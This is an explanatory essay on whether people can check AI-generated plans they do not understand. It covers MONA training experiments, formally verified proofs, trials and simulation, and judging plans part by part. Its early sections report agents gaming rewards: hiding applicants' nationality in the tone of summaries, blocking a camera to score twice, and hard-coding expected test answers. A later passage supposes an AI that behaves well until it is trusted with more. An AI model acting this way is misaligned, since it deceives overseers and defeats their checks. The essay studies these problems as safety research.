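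It had learned to convey nationality through tone. It wrote that a Welsh woman who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 had a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but that an English woman with the same finances had "very little disposable income". Someone who read only one of these summaries would have little reason to suspect anything. The MONA agent got about 70 percent of the decisions right, which is roughly the best possible score without using nationality.

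The third test was a simple grid world in which the agent was supposed to push one block into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected the block going in. Ordinary training taught the agent to obstruct the camera's view and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that in the data the researchers released for one version of this test, the ordinary agent did this 91.5 percent of the time and the MONA agent never did. The MONA agent did what its designers intended 99.9 percent of the time.

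However, that overseer had perfect foresight. When Heath replaced it with one that had learned from examples to recognise good and bad behaviour, the best agent still never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath attributes the low rate mainly to too little training. The run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it is weak evidence of how well an imperfect overseer could do.

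The agent cheated again when approval depended on outcomes. In a variation on the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the decision, and judged the agent's summary by the result. The agent learned to pass the applicant's nationality to the copy through tone. The researchers expect similar trouble if an overseer relies on a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. Traders might notice the coded nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then reward the summary without knowing why it worked, and so would again be approving things on trust.

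MONA also does not prevent an agent from taking a single step that looks good but is not. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report in *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, that their agent sometimes wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test. This is a serious limitation for tool AI, because a program that gives a council two hundred changes to approve in a single vote is taking one very large step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps no bigger than people can evaluate accurately. The council would then have to judge the plan in parts, which works only if the parts can be judged separately.

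### The price of caution

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA may make an AI less capable. An agent trained this way doesn't learn strategies that nobody understands, whether they are harmful or excellent. AlphaGo's Move 37 would have been difficult or impossible for it to learn, because a human overseer wouldn't have seen the point of the move. Farquhar and colleagues thought this loss of capability was probably worth accepting for AI far more capable than people, but they advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes could do only limited damage.

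Their experiments don't show much about how large this loss would be. They chose tasks that ordinary training would exploit, so most of the performance MONA gave up came from cheating. For example, ordinary training's extra 30 points in the loan test came entirely from using nationality. When a commenter asked for tests on tasks not selected this way, one of the researchers agreed they would be valuable but said the team had struggled to get even ordinary training to work in more realistic settings.

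*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) argues that an AI that limits itself to decisions it can explain isn't making the best decisions, that this could be dangerous, and that people should discourage it. It also argues that some decisions can't have an explanation that is both complete and simpler than the decision. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten all of them without losing information.

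That proves some such decisions exist, but not that the most useful plans are among them. A reviewer also needs only an explanation that gets the important results right, not a complete one. Yampolskiy's point about the harm of rejecting unexplained plans is harder to answer. If the AI's protein would cure cancer, and doctors refuse it because nobody can explain how it works, people it could have saved will die.

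Whether to trust a plan depends on the stakes as well as the odds. If a good plan brings a gain G and a bad one a loss L, carrying it out is worthwhile on average when the odds that it is good, multiplied by G, exceed L. In the earlier example, the odds without useful review were 9 to 1, so trusting a plan was worthwhile if a bad one would do less than nine times as much harm as a good one would do good. With a reviewer who could tell most good plans from bad ones, that limit rose to about 43 times. A new bus timetable would probably be worth trying even without useful review, since the council can bring back the old one if it fails. A plan that could permanently damage the whole city might not be worth the risk even with that reviewer.

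## Can a plan be checked without being understood?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane worked out, in 1971, how it relieves pain. They didn't need to know, because patients who took it felt better. People rely on many other things they can't explain, because somebody has tested them. A council might hope to treat its transport plan the same way. If it can check that the plan works, perhaps it doesn't have to either reject a plan it doesn't understand or accept it on trust.

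### Turning the cube

Suppose a program displays eighteen turns as the solution to a scrambled Rubik's Cube. Anyone can check the solution in less than a minute by making the turns and looking at the cube, without knowing what any of the turns is for.

Finding the turns is much harder. Each of the six faces can make a quarter turn in either direction or a half turn, so there are 18 possible first turns. Turning the same face again achieves nothing that a single turn couldn't, which leaves 15 choices for every later turn. The number of sequences of n turns is therefore

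18 × 15ⁿ⁻¹

or about 1.8 × 10²¹ for eighteen turns.

If the program also reports that no shorter solution exists, turning the cube won't confirm it. Someone has to rule out every sequence of seventeen turns or fewer, and there are more than 10²⁰ of those.

In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky used Rubik's Cube to argue that out-planning humanity takes more than running human thought on faster hardware. He wrote that people still couldn't compute the shortest solution for every cube. That was true in the sense that nobody had a table of shortest solutions for all 43 quintillion positions, but programs could already find the shortest solution to any particular cube. The computer scientist Richard Korf published one in 1997 that used a table of how many turns it takes to solve the corners alone, and similar tables for the edges. If the corners need at least nine more turns and only eight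 remain, the program can abandon that line of search without missing a solution. This lets a computer prove that a solution is the shortest, though a person still has to trust the search or repeat it.

Someone who just wants a solved cube can ignore all this. Likewise, the council needs to know that its two hundred changes will do what it wants, but it doesn't need proof that they are the best possible. It would be in a strong position if it could check that the changes will work as easily as someone can check a cube's solution by turning the cube.

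NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Computer scientists have long expected that many of these problems can't be solved quickly. In October 2026, OpenAI's models disproved a stronger version of this expectation, the exponential time hypothesis, so finding solutions may be easier than people assumed. This doesn't weaken the case for checking, because a reviewer only needs checking to be easy, and it stays as easy as before if programs get better at finding solutions.

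### Proofs that nobody has to follow

Mathematics is the best current example of people accepting an AI's work without understanding it. On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day, the company had a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. It released both versions with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

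A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can check each one mechanically. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that the aim is to keep expertise and persuasion from influencing the result. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks the proof in the same way whether a professor, a crank or a language model wrote it.

Human readers are less dependable. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the flaw. Harald Helfgott announced a proof in 2013 that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, then had to repair it, and the argument grew to more than 500 pages. A formal check confirmed it in November 2026. The same month, according to Quanta Magazine, the start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite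 simple groups, a result spread over tens of thousands of pages that no human had fully understood. In the process, the company found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

The proof checker Lean can make people certain that a statement is true even if nobody understands the proof, but only the statement as someone has written it in Lean. Suppose someone writes out Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any integer n greater than 2, but forgets to require that a, b and c be positive. Then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and a program could refute the statement in one line. Lean would correctly certify the refutation, because the statement as written is false.

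noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a post on a company blog, looked for problems of this kind and some cruder ones in ten of OpenAI's results. A Lean file can contain the word "sorry", which marks a gap in the proof and lets the rest go through, or it can add assumptions of its own. The main files for the ten results did neither. A computer can search for such things, but a person has to read the formal statement and decide whether it is the conjecture in the title. A mistake there sets off no alarm, and the result is a true theorem about something else.

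Checking the formal statement takes much less work than reading the proof. When Anthropic's AI agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, they wrote about 13 million lines of code, but a person needs to read only the statement and the definitions it depends on. Someone still has to do that reading, however. OpenAI released results on 372 open problems on October 6. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42 percent came with a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The statement can also differ from the publicity. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* noted that OpenAI's published work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, made a narrower claim than the announcement.

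Mathematicians also want to understand a proof, not just to be certain that it is correct. OpenAI called its October manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 papers, they could use those ideas to do all sorts of new things, some of practical value. He added that this wouldn't matter to anyone happy to leave the understanding to AI as well.

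### What a theorem has that a plan lacks

A mathematician who has a certificate knows that the theorem is true, even if she doesn't follow the proof and so misses its ideas. The council, however, could end up with a plan that passes every test and still does harm.

A theorem's statement contains everything the proof has to establish, but the council's test may leave something out. The council could add the night buses and still forget the ambulances or the Saturday market on Mill Street. Programmers have a similar problem when they try to prove that software does what its users want, since writing down exactly what users want can take as much work as writing the software. An AI could help list the requirements, but somebody then has to judge whether the list is complete, which requires much of the knowledge of the city that the test was supposed to replace.

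Mathematics is also a closed system. Its rules are all explicit, and no discovery about the world will make a proved theorem false. But a transport plan depends on many things outside the plan, such as whether drivers obey the signs and employers change their hours, and the plan itself may change some of them.

A bad proof does very little damage. OpenAI withdrew three of its October proofs and repaired fourteen others, and the errors caused no physical damage in the meantime. Leech and colleagues considered such corrections normal for mathematics at the frontier.

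These differences also affect how good the plans are likely to be. Developers can train a system on mathematics by letting a program mark its answers. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of the AI industry, wondered whether OpenAI's system was a real step towards general intelligence or a clever use of Lean in a field where answers are easy to verify. He wrote that too few details were public to tell how well its success would generalise outside mathematics. Even if it generalises very well, the council still won't have a kernel to check transport plans.

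### Testing a plan in the world

The council has other ways to test a plan, and they are what people use for most things they don't understand.

A trial can establish what a treatment such as Yudkowsky's cancer protein does without anyone knowing why. How much a trial reveals about rare harms depends on its size. If a treatment harms a fraction p of patients, the chance that a trial of n patients includes no such case is

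(1 − p)ⁿ

A trial of 300 people has about a 5 percent chance of missing a harm that affects one patient in a hundred, and a 97 percent chance of missing one that affects one in ten thousand. A trial also can't show harms that appear after it ends, and its results may not hold if conditions change when everyone adopts the plan, as they did when more drivers began following the same navigation advice. Some plans can't be tried first because they have to be carried out everywhere at once.

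Simulation avoids the danger and most of the expense. Engineers can run a virtual city through ten years of traffic overnight, close every bridge in turn and see what breaks. But the results show what would happen if the city worked like the simulation, and a program that searches for high scores will tend to find plans that score well because of the differences between the two. Suppose it tries 1,000 plans, each of which would really save two minutes per trip, and the simulator's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of one minute. The plan with the highest estimate will appear to save a little over five minutes, and the extra three minutes are entirely error. The more plans the program tries, the larger the error in the highest estimate is likely to be.

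A second simulator can catch this if different people build it from different data. It would estimate about two minutes for the winning plan, unless it happened to share the first one's mistakes. Engineers could also ask the AI for a better simulator instead of a plan, then compare its predictions with traffic records that the AI never saw. Misleading them this way would be harder for the AI than slanting a single plan, because the simulator would have to predict thousands of ordinary days correctly. The simulator could still be wrong about a situation that no record covers.

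The council might do best to try the plan on the real city in steps it can undo. It could close Mill Street with a row of cones for a month and see what happens. If the closure does c dollars of damage a week, the council takes d weeks to notice and reopening the street takes r weeks, the loss is c(d + r). At $20,000 a week, with three weeks to notice and one to reopen, the mistake costs $80,000. If the damage shows up only in next year's employment figures, the same mistake costs more than a million dollars. Reopening the street also won't bring back a shop that has closed in the meantime. A trial like this works well for harms that are quick, visible and temporary, as many of the harms from a street plan are.

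A good track record is some evidence too. Someone who knows nothing about an adviser except that its last n plans all worked might use an old rule of Laplace's and put the chance that the next one works at

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

By Laplace's rule of succession, after fifty good bus timetables in a row, the probability that the AI's next plan will be good is about 98 percent. But the rule assumes the next plan is the same kind of thing as the previous fifty, and the redesign of a whole city isn't. The record is also weaker evidence if the AI has been updated since. And the AI may be behaving well while the stakes are low because it expects to be trusted with something bigger later, in which case it would produce the same fifty timetables as an honest one.

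Finally, the council could ask other AIs to review the plan. This can help because a flaw that is hard to find may be easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. A reviewing program might report that the plan leaves the hospital without a bus after midnight, and a clerk could confirm this from the timetable in five minutes. It is harder to know what to conclude when the reviewers report no flaws. If two reviewers each miss 20 percent of bad plans, and their mistakes are independent, only 4 percent will get past both. If they are copies of the same model, they may miss the same plans, in which case the second adds almost nothing. Having the AIs argue against each other may help, but somebody must still decide which of them is right.

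### Could people check a plan to save the world?

Yudkowsky thinks all such checks fail when they matter most. In *AGI Ruin*, he assumes that somebody will need to use AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He claims that no AI output is both powerful enough for this and "humanly checkable" before people use it.

The plan would depend on something people don't know, as an air conditioner would for someone in the thirteenth century. People also understand the world only partly, so they couldn't predict the plan's results by reading it. Testing it on a small scale might not help either, since the plan has to change the whole world and a serious mistake could leave nobody to try again. An AI that wants to deceive people can also choose what to show them.

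Yudkowsky had already conceded that mathematics is different. In a 2021 debate, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied with a story in which aliens offer a safe superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of one hard theorem. He agreed that there would then be a plausible way to save the world, because a fairly shallow AI might find the proof and nobody would have to understand it. But he didn't think that getting an AI to help with alignment, the problem of making AI do what people want, was anything like that. Five years later, AI produces machine-readable proofs of very hard theorems, but nobody has a way to turn such a proof into a safe superintelligence.

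Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had long argued with Yudkowsky about these questions, thought the claim in *AGI Ruin* was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In his experience of research and development, checking work is far easier than producing it in almost every field. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. It is much easier for physicists to see that general relativity explains the evidence than it would have been for them to invent the theory. A buyer can test a computer chip by running programs on it. So people might be able to recognise good alignment research from an AI even if they couldn't have done it themselves.

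Several readers objected that the people in these examples are mostly trying to do good work, and that checking may be much harder when the author is trying to hide a flaw. Christiano replied that someone who tries as hard as possible to make a chip that people will think is useful will usually make a useful one. He argued that making a chip that only seems useful is possible but harder, and that recognising a sound argument that the chip is useless would still be easier than designing the deception. This reply is fairly convincing for chips, which buyers can run for a week, but less so for a plan whose results arrive all at once or in twenty years.

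John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, traced most of his disagreement with Christiano to this question. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he wrote that if he believed checking solutions was generally easy, his other views on AI would mostly match Christiano's. He had argued that in many fields the hard part is knowing which questions to ask. Someone who isn't a programmer can see that software runs, but may not think to ask whether anyone will be able to modify it next year. He also thought that ordinary products like refrigerators and keyboards often have flaws their buyers don't notice. A commenter answered that this hardly matters unless it would be easier to build a better refrigerator from scratch than to notice the old one's flaws.

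The commenter can be right that checking a plan is easier than making one, even if Wentworth is right that checking isn't easy. Suppose a plan would take human researchers a thousand years to devise and a hundredth of that effort to check. Checking it would still take ten years, and a council, or a government in a crisis, may have a month. Christiano's examples are good support for the claim that checking is easier than making, but tool AI needs checking to be easy enough for the people who have to do it in the time they have.

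In another exchange, commenters on *AGI Ruin* discussed what happens when the checker makes mistakes. One reader argued that because verifying proofs is easier than writing them, people could use AI to improve their judgement of an AI's work. Another replied that a very powerful search is safe only if the checking is extremely reliable, since the AI can otherwise find a bad candidate that passes. The second reader thought that having people check an AI scientist's attempt to cure cancer would help only a little, and recalled how bitterly translators had complained about being given machine translations.

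This argument is a good reason to trust Lean's kernel much more than a human panel. But it doesn't show that the panel is useless, because an AI doesn't always search for whatever will get past its reviewers. How hard it searches depends partly on its training, and the reviewers can also test what they approve.

Yudkowsky's claim also assumes that one decisive act is needed. Some of his critics expected people to use AI in many smaller ways, such as doing safety research and setting up regulators and monitoring systems, and to give it a little more responsibility each time. No single output would have to save the world, and people could check each one and correct mistakes as they went. Yudkowsky's side answered that somebody else would build a dangerous AI before this careful process got very far. The two sides disagree about how much time there is, and facts about checking won't settle that.

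The reader who wanted to use AI to improve people's judgement suggested giving reviewers criticisms written by an AI. The same reader also suggested splitting up the work of judging, so that nobody has to take in the whole answer at once. The council would then consider its two hundred changes a few at a time, which will help only if making a sound decision on each change produces a sound plan overall.

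## When can a plan be judged part by part?

No single person understands all of a modern airliner, but each part has engineers who understand it, and others understand how the parts fit together. The fuel pump's designers promise a certain flow at a certain pressure, and the engine's designers can rely on that figure without taking a pump apart. If a tool AI's plans could be divided into parts in the same way, people could assess a plan too large for any one of them to understand as a whole.

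### The two watchmakers

Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that most complicated things can be divided into parts like this. He explained part of the reason with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Both make watches with 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by customers phoning, but Hora prospers while Tempus loses his shop. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable pieces of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger piece, and joins ten of the larger pieces into a watch, so a phone call undoes only the piece he is working on.

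Suppose the phone rings with probability p = 0.01 each time either of them adds a part. To get n parts in a row without a call, a watchmaker will on average have to add

((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1) / p

parts, counting those that fall off again. Tempus needs 1,000 in a row, which takes about 2.3 million additions. Hora needs only ten in a row, which takes 10.6 additions, but has to do it for 100 small pieces, ten larger ones and the watch itself. That makes 111 pieces and about 1,170 additions, so Tempus takes roughly 2,000 times as long. Simon estimated 4,000, because he charged Hora only five parts' work per attempt, though most attempts run to all ten.

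A reviewer who has to keep a whole plan in mind to judge any of it is much like Tempus, while one who can judge one part, write down the verdict and stop thinking about it is more like Hora.

Few real things come apart as cleanly as Hora's watch. Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* if the parts within each group affect each other strongly and the groups affect each other only weakly. His example is a perfectly insulated building. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. The temperature Tᵢ of cubicle i changes at the rate

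dTᵢ/dt = Σ rᵢⱼ (Tⱼ − Tᵢ)

where the sum runs over the other cubicles j, and rᵢⱼ measures how easily heat passes between i and j. It is large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours on either side of a thick wall, and zero for cubicles that don't touch. After a few hours, all the cubicles in a room have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ. After a few days the whole building is equally warm. In the meantime, one thermometer per room is enough to predict what will happen.

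A plan for a city would be easy to review if the city's districts worked like those rooms. For the first few weeks, traffic in each district would depend almost entirely on the changes made there. Over the years, as people moved house and changed jobs, the districts would affect each other, but only through a few totals, such as the number of cars crossing each bridge in the morning. Each engineer could study one district's side streets and give the others only those totals.

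### A tree of questions

A plan is decomposable for a reviewer if someone can arrange its assessment as a tree of questions, and the reviewer can answer each question from a short statement and the answers to the questions below it. The top question in the council's tree is whether the plan's results would be acceptable. A question below it might be whether night workers could still get to work, and below that, whether a bus would still stop near the hospital after midnight. A clerk can answer the last question from one page of the timetable. Whoever answers the question about night workers reads the clerk's answer and those about the airport and the bakeries, without needing to open the timetable.

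The statements have to be short. Otherwise every plan would qualify, because the tree could be a single question with the whole plan attached. The definition also depends on the reviewer, because a councillor may not understand a page that is enough for a traffic engineer to answer a question.

If each question covers ten things, a plan with 1,000 steps needs 111 questions. At an hour each, one person could answer them in about three weeks. A plan with a million steps would need 111,111 questions, but they would be no harder, and a thousand people could answer them in the same three weeks. This is why the general approach, which researchers call factored cognition, appeals to people who want human judgement to keep up with AI.

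The answers also have to remain true once the rest of the plan is settled. Simon imagined a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who guessed would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 attempts are enough, because the click shows that one dial is right whatever the other nine are set to. If the dials don't click, the burglar can still test a combination in a second by pulling the handle, but that only shows whether all ten dials are right together. Similarly, a simulator that reports only the city's average commute tests only the plan as a whole.

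### When two harmless steps do harm

Suppose each of the council's two hundred changes removes five parking spaces. Hardly anyone would object to losing five, but losing 1,000 might ruin the shops. It is still possible to judge this harm part by part, because the total is just a sum,

H = h₁ + h₂ + … + h₂₀₀

and somebody can collect the two hundred figures and add them up.

That doesn't work for the closures of Mill Street and Bridge Street, each of which does little harm only while the other street stays open. If these are changes 57 and 143, the total harm is

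H = Σ hᵢ + Σ hᵢⱼ + …

where hᵢⱼ is the extra harm from making changes i and j together, and the dots stand for larger combinations. Here h₅₇ and h₁₄₃ are both close to zero and the extra harm is large, so a reviewer could study each change for a year and approve both.

A reviewer would have to consider every pair of steps to be sure of catching such cases. A plan with n steps contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 19,900 for the council's plan and 499,500 for a plan with 1,000 steps. At one minute per pair, checking the larger plan would take one person more than four working years. Checking its roughly 166 million groups of three steps at the same rate would take nearly 1,400 working years, and some harms may arise only from a combination of four or even ten steps.

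Good grouping makes this far easier. If a reviewer sorts the 1,000 steps into groups of ten, and those groups into larger groups of ten, as Hora did, and compares only things in the same group, 4,995 pairs remain, a hundredth of the original number. Of these, 4,500 are pairs of steps and the rest are pairs of groups. Nobody directly compares the other 495,000 pairs of steps, and somebody has to know that it is safe to skip them. Suppose one pair in 100,000 is harmful and the harmful pairs are scattered at random. The plan would then contain about five of them, and the reviewer would have about a 4 percent chance of finding any. A reviewer who had put Mill Street and Bridge Street in the same group would have found the problem with closing both, but would have needed to know the city well to choose that group.

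Simon suggested that "most things are only weakly connected with most other things", so people can describe the world tolerably well while ignoring nearly all its possible interactions. The philosopher Paul Cilliers, in his introduction to a reprint of Simon's *The architecture of complexity*, thought this "a little optimistic". Complex systems also have connections that cut across the hierarchy, and because these are nonlinear, their effects are hard to predict. Simon may well be right about most connections, which is enough for a tolerable description, but a reviewer who wants to prevent disasters has to worry about the exceptions.

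Airliners have such exceptions too. An older European rule, reproduced in the US Federal Aviation Administration's *JAR 25.1309 Equipment, systems and installations* (2022), told manufacturers to consider an aircraft's systems "separately and in relation to other systems". Considering them in relation to each other is the difficult part. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after take-off, killing all 346 people aboard. Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down by itself. Boeing had designed it for certain high-speed turns, then modified it to work at low speeds as well, and in doing so made a fairly mild system much more aggressive.

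Afterwards the FAA asked a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to review how it had approved the aircraft. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (JATR, 2019), concluded that the procedure for approving changes to an existing aircraft worked for separate changes but didn't deal adequately with their cumulative effects or with how systems worked together. The procedure also didn't require anyone to analyse all the interactions at the level of the whole aircraft. The documents submitted to the FAA didn't evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function" (quoted in the news report *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*).

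Until 2024, the FAA's rules could allow an aircraft to have a hidden fault that would be catastrophic only in combination with another fault. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) requires manufacturers to limit the likelihood that two failures together cause a catastrophe, even if one could go unnoticed for several flights. It also makes the standards for different systems more consistent, because a hazard could previously fall into a gap between them. A tree of questions has a similar gap when nobody thought to include a necessary question.

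Even so, JATR put the worldwide rate at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, so judging a machine largely by its parts can evidently work very well. But aircraft designers keep systems separate and have decades of accidents to learn from. A council reviewing a new kind of plan has no such record, and the program that produced the plan may not have been required to keep the plan's parts separate.

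### Search and design

Airliners are easier to review because the people who designed them also needed to understand them. Alex Flint's essay *Search versus design* (2020) argues that human designers alternate between building something and reorganising it so that they can understand it and build further. A programmer might write one long, messy procedure, notice that thirty lines of it find the lowest point of a curve, and move those lines into a separate function with a sentence describing what it does. After that, the programmer only has to remember the description.

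Flint calls such a sentence a helpful story, meaning one that is both simple and accurate. A story is accurate if people can treat the thing as though it were that simple without being harmed or surprised. While writing a small program for the essay, Flint got a "403 Forbidden" error from an online service and assumed, by the usual convention, that something was wrong with the login. The service also gave that error for projects that didn't exist yet. The story that the error meant a login problem was simple but inaccurate, and Flint spent some time looking for the fault in the wrong place.

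On this account, a thing is fully comprehensible if it has a helpful story, its parts are comprehensible, and joining them takes only limited extra work. A car meets this definition because the owner can learn to drive it from a few pages, a mechanic can understand the engine, and an engineer can understand the fuel injector. An oak tree does not meet it, although people have studied trees for centuries.

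In *search*, by contrast, someone specifies a test, and a program tries many candidates and keeps the one that does best. Developers train neural networks this way, and Karnofsky's pseudocode for a tool also describes a search. Nothing in this process rewards a plan for being easy to break into parts. Because most possible programs are too tangled to understand, Flint expects a search that ignores comprehensibility to produce tangled programs too.

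The result of a search may still come with a simple description of how to use it. For example, users of a neural network that labels photographs of cats and dogs may only need to know that it takes in a picture and gives out a label. Likewise, the council's plan comes with the claim that carrying out its two hundred changes will shorten the average commute by a fifth. That claim describes the promised result, but it doesn't divide the plan into parts that the councillors could judge separately.

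Searches sometimes produce things with understandable parts. One reader of the essay pointed out that evolution, which is also a search, gave animals stomachs, bones and muscles whose functions people can work out. Simon had already used the watchmakers to explain this. Evolution can reach a complicated form much faster through simpler forms that are stable by themselves, so most complicated forms that exist are built up in layers. Another reader replied that people soon reach the limits of this understanding, and that much of medicine still consists of trying things and keeping whatever seems to help. Simon also suggested that people may see hierarchies everywhere partly because they fail to notice anything else. This matters for tool AI because a program can score a plan highly without understanding it, and so may choose kinds of plans that people would never have noticed.

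An explanation worked out afterwards may not cover every case. Flint describes a project that trained neural networks for medical predictions so that a decision tree, a simple chart of yes-or-no questions, would give similar answers. On one task the tree agreed with the network in about 85 to 90 percent of cases. In the rest, where a doctor would most want an explanation, the tree gave the opposite answer and was no help in understanding the network's.

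Christiano, commenting on the essay, suggested asking why a thing works. A designed bridge works because of its story, meaning the engineer's sound reasons for choosing each beam. Something a program found by search works because of the evaluation, since the program would have discarded it if it had failed. He added that most practical things work for a mixture of both reasons, because designers also test and revise, and that many things work because they resemble earlier things that did. But if a program searches for a plan and a helpful story together, the story still isn't why the plan works, and he thought this might be about as bad for safety as searching for a plan alone. Flint replied that an air conditioner doesn't work because of its instruction manual either, and that what matters is whether the manual is true.

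Both points seem right, and Christiano's distinction affects how much evidence there is that the manual is true. If an engineer is wrong about what the beams can carry, the bridge will probably collapse, so a bridge that stands is some evidence for the engineer's account. But a plan that a program found by testing would work just as well with a false account attached, so its success gives the council very little evidence that the account is accurate.

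The council could ask for the best plan that can be judged part by part. Suppose a program compares a million plans, and the time they would actually save per trip follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of two minutes. The best plan will save about 9.7 minutes. If one plan in a thousand can be judged part by part, and those plans are otherwise no better or worse than the rest, the best of them will save about 6.5 minutes. The council would give up about a third of the benefit for a plan it could assess. That seems worthwhile for an ordinary city, though a council with a less careful rival might find it harder to accept.

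Insisting on a plan that people can understand may often sacrifice less quality. Flint discusses the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who suspects that most opaque prediction models can be replaced with understandable ones that are about as accurate. Limited data can't single out one best model, so many models perform almost equally well, and at least one of them is probably simple. The same may be true of transport plans, since traffic simulators are too imprecise to single out one best plan. This is less likely for problems with very few good solutions.

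Flint hoped that researchers would automate design, so that it could benefit from more computing power as search does, but admitted that nobody knew how. Language models have since made some progress towards this. They learned to program from human code and, like people, usually divide their programs into named functions with comments, though the comments can be wrong.

### Filling the gaps in a person's plan

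People can also make sure that a plan can be judged part by part by writing the outline themselves. Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell describe this approach in *What is a Tool?* (2024). People usually make plans with gaps. Someone driving from San Francisco to Las Vegas might decide to take the I-5 south, turn off near Bakersfield and cross the Mojave Desert, and leave the petrol stops and exact exits for later. This is sensible because the choices left for later hardly affect each other, except through a few things like the total time. If each choice depended on all the others, the driver would have to settle everything before leaving home.

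Wentworth and Lorell define a tool as something that makes a class of similar gaps in plans easy to fill. A screwdriver turns screws in many projects, so its owner can plan a bookcase without working out how to drive each screw. A tool must also not interfere with the rest of the project. A screwdriver that shot flames out of the back would be a bad tool for building a wooden house, however well it turned screws.

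*Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* (2024) applies this to AI. An AI is *corrigible*, roughly speaking, if people can correct it and it doesn't resist. The paper proposes that this amounts to being a good tool, which would fill the gap it was given, have few effects on anything else, and let people see what it was doing and change course. Someone who asks for yoghurt also expects, without saying so, that the shopper won't spend their life savings on it. Wentworth and Lorell think unspoken limits like this are part of what makes a task a gap in a larger plan.

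The council could work this way by deciding for itself to move traffic away from the school, keep the hospital within reach at night and leave fares alone, then asking the AI to time the signals on twelve junctions. The councillors would have written the top of the tree themselves and would need to check only the lowest questions. This would protect the city well as long as the new timings didn't cause trouble elsewhere.

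The drawback is that the outline is limited by what its writers can think of. If the best plan for the city depends on an arrangement that no councillor would think of, the council will never ask for its parts. Wentworth and Lorell accept this limit, and argue that people can't hand a tool a problem they are confused about. In their view, nobody can just tell a corrigible AI to "solve alignment", because working out which smaller problems to give it is most of the job. They also admit that they can't yet define precisely what counts as a side effect, since that depends on how people naturally divide up their problems, which nobody has been able to describe.

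A commenter on *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* suggested a less restrictive rule. The AI could propose plans with any number of side effects, as long as it listed the predictable ones and people approved them. The commenter expected the list to be short enough for a person to understand, because even a superintelligent AI could predict a plan's effects only up to a point. Under this rule, the council could consider plans it hadn't outlined itself. It would learn what closing both Mill Street and Bridge Street would do before approving the plan, provided the AI listed the combined effects of all the changes and left out nothing the council would care about.

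## Where does judging a plan part by part fail?

If an AI lists everything its plan will do, the council has another long document to check. Christiano proposed a way for people to check documents of almost any length. One person gets a question and a limited time to answer it, say a day, and can pass smaller questions to helpers, who have the same time limit and can divide their questions further. This produces a tree of questions like the council's, in which even the person at the top hasn't read the plan.

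Nobody could hire enough helpers for a very large plan, so Christiano wanted AI to take their place. Developers would train a model to imitate a person who has helpers, then use that model as the helper in the next round of training. If each person asks two questions, n rounds produce a model that approximates a team of 2ⁿ people, or about a million after twenty rounds. Christiano hoped such a model could judge things no individual can grasp, while doing only what sensible people would do with small questions.

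This is the most ambitious form of factored cognition. Barnes and Christiano explained in *Debate update* (2020) that it assumes much of what an AI knows is supported by an argument whose every step people can understand, even if the whole argument is far too long for anyone to read.

### One mistake in a thousand

Suppose a plan has 1,000 parts and reviewers judge each part correctly 99.9 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that they judge every part correctly is

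0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If the council rejects a plan whenever a reviewer objects to any part, it will reject almost two-thirds of good plans. But it can't ignore lone objections, because a lone objection may point to a flaw that matters.

To have a 99 percent chance of getting every part right, the reviewers would need to be about 99.999 percent accurate, and trying harder is unlikely to get them there. But the council could have three people judge each part and go with the majority. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong about a given part only about three times in a million, so the chance of getting all 1,000 parts right rises to 99.7 percent. The council can therefore nearly eliminate errors from independent mistakes by paying three times as much for review.

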